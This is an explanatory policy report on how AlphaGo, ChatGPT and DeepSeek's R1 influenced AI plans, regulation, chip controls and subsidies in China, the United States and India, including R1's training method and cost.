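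China's science ministry had its own interest in a big plan. Triolo and Webster argue in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) that the ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. The Internet Plus plan of 2016 had shared responsibility for AI among four agencies, but the national plan put its implementing office inside the science ministry. The other agencies objected, or at least did not give way, and 15 bodies had a part in the office when it opened in November 2017.

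Chinese officials also followed American policy closely. Ding reports that Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" rose most steeply in 2016 just after Lee Sedol's defeat, and jumped again in October, when the first Obama report came out. But searches measure public curiosity and are weak evidence of what ministers were thinking. Analysts have pointed to similarities between the American reports and the Chinese plan. Beijing had approved the drafting before the reports appeared, so they cannot explain the decision to write a plan, but they could well have influenced its contents. Ding also warns about "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that another country reads events the way one's own does.

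The opening of the plan, as translated in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), is consistent with this account. It says that major developed countries were making AI a national strategy and that China had to take the initiative, and it lists the Internet Plus plan among the foundations already in place. It does not mention AlphaGo, but this is weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence, since few governments would publicize a foreign company's victory at their own country's game.

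The United States produced a national AI research strategy in 2016 even though it had suffered no defeat at Go, since an American company owned AlphaGo. Neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012, and companies everywhere were investing in them. China would probably have written a national AI plan within a few years even if Lee Sedol had won.

Kania judges that AlphaGo "catalyzed in part" the decision to develop China's AI plan, which built on earlier research led by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Ding calls the match "one turning point" but rejects the idea that China's AI planning began with this plan. He traces its emphasis on home-grown innovation and megaprojects to a 2006 science plan. The two agree more than the popular story suggests, because Kania explains a decision made in mid-2016 and Ding mostly explains where the plan's contents came from.

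The attribution test is less conclusive for China than for South Korea. Some of the planning predates the match. New money cannot be separated from existing spending, because the State Council set targets for the size of the industry without giving a total budget, and much of the spending came from cities. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared. Critics had complained that earlier megaprojects repackaged existing programmes. Internal decision records remain closed. The match most likely brought forward the leadership's decision to have a single national plan, perhaps by a year or two, and had much less effect on the plan's contents.

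### Did China meet its targets?

The State Council set targets for three dates. "Core" AI here means general-purpose technology such as algorithms, chips and computer vision, and "related" industries include makers of smart vehicles.

| Year | Technology | Core industry, yuan | Related industries, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
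| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and a world lead in some technologies | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

China's targets required the fastest growth before 2020. A market research firm that Ding cites expected China's AI industry to reach about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the 2020 target meant growing tenfold in three years, or by about 115% a year. Reaching the later targets would then take growth of 20% to 22% a year.

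China seems to have met the financial targets for the core industry. Most published estimates for 2020 are around or above the target of 150 billion yuan, and in 2023 Chinese officials put the figure at 500 billion, which would mean passing the 2025 target two years early. These numbers deserve some suspicion because the targets measure gross output, which includes sales between companies, and the line between core and related industries is vague enough that a ministry can reclassify a good deal of business. The 2017 baseline may also use a narrower definition than the later counts.

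The technological targets are harder to judge. In 2017 the drafters already claimed a world lead in recognising speech and images, but China was clearly behind in language models in 2020, when GPT-3 came out. China arguably met its 2025 target of leading in some technologies, since Chinese companies were by then making some of the best open-weight models. The main exception is high-end chips, which the drafters named as a weakness in 2017. China still has only a small fraction of America's AI compute.

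It is unclear how much of this progress China owes to the plan. Creemers called it "not a moonshot" because the State Council had issued a long list of wishes instead of a single clear task. Triolo and Webster predicted in 2017 that private companies would make China a leader in several uses of AI by 2030, whether or not the government's plan was the deciding factor. That year the government chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as its "national team" for AI. DeepSeek, whose R1 model caused the next great alarm in Washington, grew out of a hedge fund and was not founded until 2023.

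## How did China respond to ChatGPT?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, China had had a national AI plan for five years, and several of its companies were already training language models. Those companies announced rival chatbots within months. The government moved more cautiously. Its first major measure was a set of rules on what chatbots may produce, and it did not publish its detailed plan to spread AI through the economy until August 2025. Some of what Beijing did in between was a response to the American chip controls of October 2022, which came before ChatGPT.

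### The chatbots of 2023

Baidu was the first large Chinese company to present a rival. It had published language models under the name Ernie since 2019, and in early February 2023 it said a chatbot was nearly finished. On 16 March its chief executive, Robin Li, unveiled Ernie Bot with short pre-recorded videos and admitted it was not perfect. "So why are we unveiling it today? Because the market demands it," he said, according to the Inquirer's *China's answer to ChatGPT?*. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% that day, a loss of $3 billion according to Taylor's *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (2023).

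Li's explanation is believable. Two days earlier, Google had announced AI tools for its email and other office software, and Microsoft was about to do the same. Baidu also didn't face its strongest competitor at home, because China had banned ChatGPT, as DW's *Tech giant Baidu leads rollout of AI chatbots* notes.

For months, though, Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to the general public either. According to Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, in effect blocked the wide release of language models for the first eight months of 2023. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes this to extreme concern about online speech. A chatbot's answers are harder to check before publication than a Chinese website's articles, because the chatbot writes a new answer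 for every user.

The regulator published draft rules in April 2023 and, with six other agencies, issued the final version, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in July. Zou and Zhang found that the measures cover services offered to the public and focus particularly on information content. The measures do not apply to companies that use a model only internally or for research. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. Chatbots must also "adhere to the core values of socialism".

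A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts a sample of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. It must answer nearly all of a third set, some of them about Chinese politics and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

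Officials tried to control content without holding back Chinese companies. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called in the same sentence for developing general AI and guarding against its risks. Draft rules that month would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. By July the agencies asked only for effective steps to improve the data, and they had added a passage encouraging Chinese work on algorithms and chips.

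China had required this assessment since 2018 from online services that could influence public opinion. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, three agencies adopted rules for AI-generated text, images and sound. Under the attribution test, ChatGPT accounts for the timing and scope of the 2023 rules, but most of the regulatory mechanisms already existed.

Ernie Bot opened to everyone on 31 August 2023, five and a half months after its launch. TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023) reports that Li expected the opening to bring in a lot of feedback for improving the model, which suggests that the delay had limited the feedback Baidu could collect. More than a million people used it on the first day, according to Fortune (2023). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the start-up Zhipu AI also won approval in the first batch. Later applicants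 still waited months. Sheehan says that the regulator began to simplify the process only in 2024, and that the government fully embraced these companies only after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

Private investment in Chinese AI companies did not increase after ChatGPT either. Sheehan cites figures showing that it fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, while AI investment rose steeply in the rest of the world. The slow approvals were one reason, but Beijing had also spent the years before 2023 disciplining its big technology companies, and many foreign funds had left.

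### Chip controls or ChatGPT?

The American controls covered Nvidia's best AI chips and the machines needed to make comparable chips. To separate their effects from ChatGPT's, it helps to ask whether Chinese officials would have wanted a given measure if the US had imposed the controls but ChatGPT had not been released, or the reverse.

| Measure | Date | Public money | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
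| Rules on generative AI | July 2023 | None | ChatGPT |
| Vouchers for renting compute | At least 17 cities by March 2024 | Typically $140,000–280,000 per company | Both |
| Third national chip fund | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Chip controls, in a series that began in 2014 |
| Shanghai's vouchers for using language models and buying training data | July 2025 | 400 million yuan | The boom in language models that followed ChatGPT |
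| Cheaper electricity for data centres in three inland regions | By March 2026 | Up to half the bill | Mostly chip controls |

The chip fund has by far the largest budget and the weakest link to ChatGPT. *Beijing answers Biden’s CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024) connects it to both the controls and the American subsidies for chipmakers that Congress approved in 2022. But the state had already created similar funds in 2014, with 138.7 billion yuan, and in 2019, with 204.2 billion, according to Caixin's *China's Big Fund III Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024). At that five-year interval, a third was due in 2024. Had it grown in the same proportion as the second, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan, some 43 billion less than its actual size, and the controls might account for that difference. However, two earlier funds are too few to establish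 a trend, and rivalry with the United States had already helped to enlarge the second. The money is also for the whole chip industry, including ordinary chips that have little to do with AI.

Compute vouchers are the clearest case of a joint effect of ChatGPT and US export controls on chips. With these vouchers, a city pays part of a start-up's bill for renting AI chips in a data centre. Before ChatGPT, few start-ups needed thousands of such chips, and without the controls they could have rented them more easily. China's technology giants were also hogging the chips that remained, according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing ‘vouchers’ to its underpowered start-ups*, a summary of press reporting. Even large companies ran short. The video platform Kuaishou had to limit how many people could use one of its AI services, according to Fortune (2024).

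The subsidies are modest. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) reports that Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered to cover costs of up to 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for compute vouchers in July 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Each voucher covers up to 30% of the rent for compute. If every company received the full 30%, the scheme would support rentals worth 2 billion yuan (about $280 million). The city's model vouchers, worth 300 million yuan, pay up to half the cost of using another company's language model. These vouchers are a way of creating customers, since no American rule had made Chinese language models scarce.

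*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to 50%, often for data centres that use Chinese-made chips. Data centres there were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who contributed to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), argues that this kind of waste is why planners now want a national network that sends computing jobs to idle machines. She thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering but can get more work out of the chips China already has.

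Sometimes the two motives conflict. The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing responded coolly. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, describes a policy of admitting some foreign chips for demanding work while Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain customers, and reported plans for up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies. A government that cared only about matching the best American chatbots would have let its companies buy all the chips they could get. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would probably have preferred that. He told an interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

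### From the Politburo to the five-year plan

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these meetings, held roughly every six weeks, an expert gives a lecture and Xi Jinping, the party's leader, tells officials in a speech what to prioritise. The April session was the 20th since that Politburo took office in October 2022, and the first on AI. The previous Politburo had held one on AI in 2018. If ChatGPT had alarmed the leadership as Sputnik alarmed Congress, the Politburo would probably have held a session on AI sooner.

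*At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), an account by the state news agency Xinhua, names no foreign company or model. Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on" and to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. He also said AI policy should be "strongly oriented toward applications" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The emphasis on chips may be connected to the American controls. The session came three months after R1, which had given the leadership a Chinese success to build on.

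Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, ten months before R1, borrowing the name from the Internet Plus policy of 2015. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the detailed plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It told ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. "Smart terminals" (devices such as AI phones, cars and robots) and AI agents are to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered an "intelligent" economy and society.

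Nobody seems to know what the percentages measure. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether they apply to the six fields or to the whole economy, and got different answers. He thinks the targets are nearly impossible to hit and mean little as numbers. *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”* (2025), from the Chinese trade publication Synced, was more hopeful. It cited research in which the length of tasks that AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months, and concluded that going from 70% to 90% would come naturally. That confuses what agents can do with how many organisations use them. A factory may take years to reorganise its work around software that already exists.

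Sheehan describes such plans as a call and response. The central government announces a priority, and local officials who want promotion do something, often anything, to serve it. After the 2017 plan, for example, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Much of this spending was wasteful, but Sheehan, who watched it at the time, believes it sped up the industry. He doubts it will work as well again. Income from land sales has fallen, and government revenue has dropped from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, so many local governments have little to spend. Richer cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen are in a better position. Ministries have also begun to issue plans for individual industries. The one for manufacturing, which CSET translated, includes a goal of having factories make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

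The national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. It is the first since ChatGPT and the first since the chip controls. AI appears 52 times in it, against six in the plan of 2021, by the count of the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's collection. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, shows what the planners have in mind:

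- more national computing hubs, and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters of AI chips
- government purchases of computing services, and lower computing costs for small companies
- the AI Plus programme, restated almost field by field
- research on agents, robots and "pathways towards general AI"
- stronger security assessments and registration of algorithms.

Observers read the plan differently. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses a promise of "extraordinary measures" and a more confident mood than five years earlier. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese models were doing. Both could be right, since a plan can mention AI constantly and still commit the state to little. Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, judges that the plan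 has many aspirations but few specifics.

### General intelligence, or AI for factories?

Analysts disagree about China's goals for AI. Some think Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system at least as capable as people at nearly every mental task. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, argues that the state builds compute centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance apply breakthroughs on a large scale. In its view, selling ordinary AI products then supports frontier research, so calling the policy "application-first" would be a mistake.

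Sheehan disagrees. He observes that the State Council's AI Plus plan does not present AGI as the source of the changes it promises, and contains relatively little on frontier models. Money, chips and skilled people are scarce in China, so he treats the decision to direct them towards applications as good evidence of what the leadership values. He concedes that the public emphasis on applications could be meant to conceal an AGI programme, as another analyst, Julian Gewirtz, has suggested.

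The documents mostly support Sheehan, though the new five-year plan does mention AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to do so. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal, and Luong writes that Chinese officials generally use it for broadly capable systems that need not match human intelligence. The writer Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, notes that the government left the term out of its 2026 work report, and infers that it sees general AI as worth exploring but not urgent. The Politburo used the same term in April 2023, so official interest is real and fairly old, but the term has never received more than a phrase or two.

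China's AI budgets are harder to interpret. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, according to estimates Luong cites. Luong also mentions a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China, which would reduce the American lead from about nine to one to under four to one. In Luong's comparison, the largest American training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These figures do not look like an all-out race to AGI, but they would be similar if China badly wanted AGI and could not buy enough chips. Luong leaves open whether the Chinese approach is a preference or a necessity.

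Public spending doesn't show whether China has a state AGI project either. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, state investment funds have gathered commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) over two decades, but these cover electric cars, telecoms and much else. RAND's *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* finds that the state increasingly spreads the costs of industrial policy across companies and banks instead of paying them itself. A state AGI project would presumably need a huge number of chips in one place, and in March 2026 planners were still proposing to study whether to build such clusters.

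The heads of the laboratories are more openly ambitious than the ministries. Liang has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's primary goal, and Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than the entire third chip fund. Baidu's Robin Li, however, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. Executives want to impress investors and recruits, so their statements are weak evidence about state policy, though Alibaba's planned spending makes its own aim more credible.

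The best reading is that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and that the state permits this and subsidises some of what they need, but puts its own effort mainly into chips and getting AI used. The Jamestown Foundation is right that the companies' and the state's aims support each other. No known budget or programme backs up the stronger claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI.

### Who did the catching up?

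The Chinese state had little to do with DeepSeek's beginnings. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that used AI to trade shares. By 2021, before the American export controls, High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own purposes. No ministry had picked DeepSeek as a national champion. Baidu, which the government had picked in 2017, released a chatbot first but later lost ground to Alibaba and much younger companies.

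The state still mattered. Alibaba had been on the government's list in 2017 too. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, a state institution, and has taken money from city governments. Public universities also trained most of DeepSeek's researchers. But the companies chose to build these models and paid for most of the work, while in 2023 the state was slowing their release to the public. Charles Sun of Yale, in DigiChina's collection, thinks that, roughly, the state now makes some choices cheaper than others and companies follow their commercial interest. He describes DeepSeek's decision to give its models away as a commercial bet that happened to suit the government. Officials had noticed the company by the time the bet succeeded. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang was at a meeting in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's annual work report.

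## What did DeepSeek's R1 change in the United States and India?

AlphaGo and ChatGPT had mostly worried governments whose own companies were behind. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed the United States, which was ahead, because a Chinese company had nearly caught up and said it had spent very little. Federal agencies and several states banned DeepSeek from government devices within weeks. In April Washington restricted exports of another Nvidia chip, though officials had been discussing that step since the Biden administration. India's government took R1 as encouragement to build models of its own.

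### How DeepSeek built R1

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown with o1 in September 2024 that this greatly improves results in mathematics and programming, but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. The model wrote 16 answers to each practice question, and a program checked them, for example by comparing a result with the known solution or by running code against tests. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Right answers then score about +1.7 and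 wrong ones about −0.6. The training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason.

With this method alone, accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates R1's reasoning as comparable to o1's.

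DeepSeek also released R1's weights for free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. OpenAI, by contrast, charged for access to o1 and kept its weights private. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 10.9 million times by September 2025.

### What the $6 million left out

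The famous figure of less than $6 million is the cost of one training run for V3, the model on which R1 was built. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at the same rate, bringing the total to $5.87 million. DeepSeek disclosed this additional cost only when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025.

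The processor time DeepSeek reported for V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used the model's size and the amount of training data to make an independent estimate of about 2.5 million hours. The reported time was still remarkably low. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model performed no better than V3 but took 30.84 million hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), or eleven times as many hours as DeepSeek reported.

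The dollar figure, though, greatly understates what it took to build R1. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as the V3 report notes, along with salaries and the purchase of DeepSeek's own cluster of 2,048 H800s. Outside estimates of V3's full cost run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The figure was usually compared with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. As CTV News points out, OpenAI has never given detailed figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the two numbers cover the same expenses.

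Researchers at OpenAI also suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had in effect paid for some of R1's development. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training data, taken from the web, contained many answers from those models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not rule out copying, but thought DeepSeek probably did not need to copy because other laboratories had since got strong results with its published method.

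### The market fall and the "Sputnik moment"

Investors reacted to R1 a week after its release, when V3's cost figure had already been public for a month. Over the weekend of 25–26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing close to $600 billion of its value. This was the biggest one-day loss for a company in American history, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The timing suggests that investors reacted more to DeepSeek's sudden fame than to its technical papers.

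They feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Analysts at the bank Cantor argued that day that cheaper AI would make companies want more computing power. The evidence so far supports Cantor, since American companies spent heavily on AI infrastructure later that year.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of President Donald Trump, made the Sputnik comparison on 26 January, when he posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025). The next day, Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" in a speech to Republican members of the House of Representatives. He sounded much less worried than Andreessen, according to Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*. He called a cheaper way of building models "a positive" and hoped American companies would find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions".

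Trump had a point, because American companies could copy DeepSeek's published method and apply it with many more chips.

### Which American measures did R1 cause?

Stargate is the clearest case of a project that R1 did not cause. On 21 January, the day after R1 appeared, OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House that they would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says construction was already under way in Texas. Quartz reports that ten buildings were going up there, and that news of a $100 billion project called Stargate had leaked in March 2024. Stargate was also not a public programme, since the announced funders were private companies and investors.

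The US Navy told its personnel on 24 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", three days before the market fall. The Pentagon began blocking it on 28 January, after employees had used it on government devices for about two days. NASA, the House of Representatives and Texas followed by the end of the month, and New York and Virginia in February, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2025). In December 2025 Congress added a ban to the annual defence act. The ban covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general, and names DeepSeek and High-Flyer specifically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act gave the defence secretary 30 days to remove the banned systems and bars contractors from using them in Pentagon work, though the Emerging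 Technology Observatory notes that he can grant waivers case by case.

DeepSeek clearly caused these measures, because the orders name it and officials could not have planned to ban a product that hardly anyone in America used before January. The measures cost little and followed a pattern Washington had set with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. They deal mainly with the risk that users' data ends up in China, which does not arise when an American company runs the open weights on its own servers.

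Some members of Congress used DeepSeek to promote older ideas. On 7 February Representative Mark Green introduced a bill to control exports of sensitive technology to China. Inside Global Tech found it identical to one he had introduced in 2023, except that Green now presented it as a response to DeepSeek.

#### The H20 chip

The American chip rules predate R1. Nvidia designed the weaker H800 to stay within the limits set in 2022. The United States tightened those limits in 2023 to cover the H800, and Nvidia responded with the even weaker H20. Biden's staff recommended restricting the H20 too, but his officials left office without doing so, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

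R1 gave supporters of that restriction a new argument. On 29 January the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which monitors the Chinese Communist Party, asked the White House to consider controls on the H20 chip and wrote that DeepSeek's model had made "extensive use" of it. DeepSeek's papers describe training on H800s. The leaders may have been referring to running the finished model, a task the H20 suits well, but their letter was weak evidence that the chip had helped to create R1.

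The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The same day, OPB (2025) carried a report that the White House had dropped the plan after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the government said the rule addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and orders. By August the administration was allowing licensed sales again.

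At the end of January, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said in Arab News' *Trump officials discussing tightening curbs on Nvidia’s China sales, sources say* that senior officials had discussed the H20 for more than half a year, and that "DeepSeek highlights it". R1 probably made the April restriction more likely and may have brought it forward. But the administration began licensing the chips four months after that restriction, so it is unlikely to have concluded from R1 that China must not have them.

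#### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, three days after R1's release and before the alarm in Washington, in an executive order that gave officials 180 days to write it. Such an order takes longer than three days to prepare, so it was probably not a response to R1. The wish to remove rules to compete with China was also older than R1, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces it to 2022. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, nevertheless said DeepSeek's success showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump had done a week before the market fall.

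R1 could still have influenced the plan's contents. The plan, which had no budget of its own, calls for the United States to have leading open models, because foreign companies and researchers may adopt them as a standard. It also calls for a government institute to test Chinese models for censorship and party propaganda. Both passages make most sense after a Chinese company had given away one of the best models available, although a Commerce Department agency had already advised against restricting open weights in July 2024. Much of the rest, as CSET describes it, concerns data centres, energy and the export of complete American packages of chips, cloud services and models. Those parts would probably look the same if R1 had never appeared.

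### Had export controls failed?

Critics of the chip controls saw R1 as proof that the controls did not work. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejects the term "Sputnik moment" but argues that R1 showed how quickly China could innovate around the restrictions. At about the same time, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match o1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* credits much of V3's performance to better algorithms and concludes that even the most effective hardware limits cannot completely stop progress.

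R1 also raised doubts about using computing power to decide which models are dangerous. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that V3's training took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, 3% of the threshold in the rule on model weights that the Biden administration had issued the week before R1. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has a different objection. He argues that the controls encourage Chinese rivals and shut American companies out of the market, Fortune reported in August 2025. Nvidia would gain from repeal, but China's support for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers fits his argument.

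Supporters of the controls drew the opposite conclusion, and could cite Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the chip embargo. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) cites Sam Bresnick of CSET, who estimated that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and thought they would take another year or two to have their full effect. Others suspected that the rules were failing for lack of enforcement. Fortune (2025) reported in January that American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained banned chips through Singapore. In April, a group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that the cluster behind V3 had probably broken existing limits on supercomputers.

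Nvidia has confirmed that the H800 chips used for R1 reached China before the 2023 rules banned them. DeepSeek therefore got them under the looser 2022 controls, so R1 is little evidence of how well the tighter ones worked. R1 does refute the hope that controls would keep Chinese companies far from the frontier, but it gives no reason to think that more chips wouldn't have helped DeepSeek.

### India builds its own models

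On 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited proposals for Indian foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt to particular uses. He compared the number of processors India was about to offer developers with the roughly 2,000 that DeepSeek had used. He hoped for results before the end of the year.

R1 clearly affected the timing and the minister's argument, but the plan and the money were already in place. India's cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) and plans that included subsidised processors and Indian-built models. The low cost figure may have mattered more to India than R1's abilities, because it made a serious attempt look affordable on that budget.

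The Indian government received more than 500 submissions, 43 of them for large language models, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. In April 2025 it chose its first developer, Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up founded in July 2023, the same month as DeepSeek. By February 2026 it was backing 12 developers. One of them is BharatGen, a group of universities and research institutes that received a large award, according to Business Today (2026).

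| Item | Crore rupees | Approximate US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, whole budget | 10,372 | 1.2 billion |
| Grants allocated to the 12 model developers | About 2,000 | 230 million |
| Award to BharatGen | 989 | 115 million |
| Processor subsidies paid out by February 2026 | 111 | 13 million |
| Sarvam's processor subsidy | 99 | 11 million |

The amounts overlap, so they cannot be added up. Little of the promised help had arrived as computing power. Two years after the cabinet's decision, the mission had paid out about 1% of its budget in processor subsidies, and nearly nine-tenths of that went to Sarvam, according to New Kerala's *Sarvam AI Launches 30B & 105B Models, Claims Edge Over Global Rivals*. But shared processors were available. India's Press Information Bureau counted more than 38,000 of them at 65 rupees (roughly 75 cents) an hour, well under half the rent that DeepSeek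 had assumed.

Sarvam's subsidy covered 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Running continuously, they would provide nearly 18 million processor hours, more than six times what DeepSeek reported for training V3. This comparison overstates Sarvam's advantage, because the company had to fit its experiments and two models into those hours. Even so, it suggests that a shortage of chips was not the company's only constraint. Sarvam's core engineering team had about 15 people, according to *3 Takeaways From the IndiaAI Summit* in the newsletter activatesignal, while DeepSeek credited well over a hundred people on the R1 paper.

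Sarvam presented its two models on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. They have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion. Sarvam trained both from scratch in India and promised to release them openly. Padmanabhan (2026) reports in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* that the smaller one was trained on 16 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, slightly more than V3. BharatGen showed a 17-billion-parameter model designed for 22 Indian languages.

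Sarvam said its models had an edge over global rivals, and its co-founder Pratyush Kumar called the result "competitive". The company had shown that a small Indian team could train a large model from scratch, which was much of what the government had asked for, but it had not reached the frontier. The newsletter praised the models but noted that leading American and Chinese laboratories typically train on clusters 10 to 50 times larger.

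The programme has also left India dependent on American hardware. Sarvam trained on Nvidia chips, and BharatGen developed its model with Nvidia. CSET judges India more reliant than China on the United States for processors and cloud services. Biden's rule on model weights would also have capped how many advanced chips most countries, including India, could buy, but Trump withdrew the rule.

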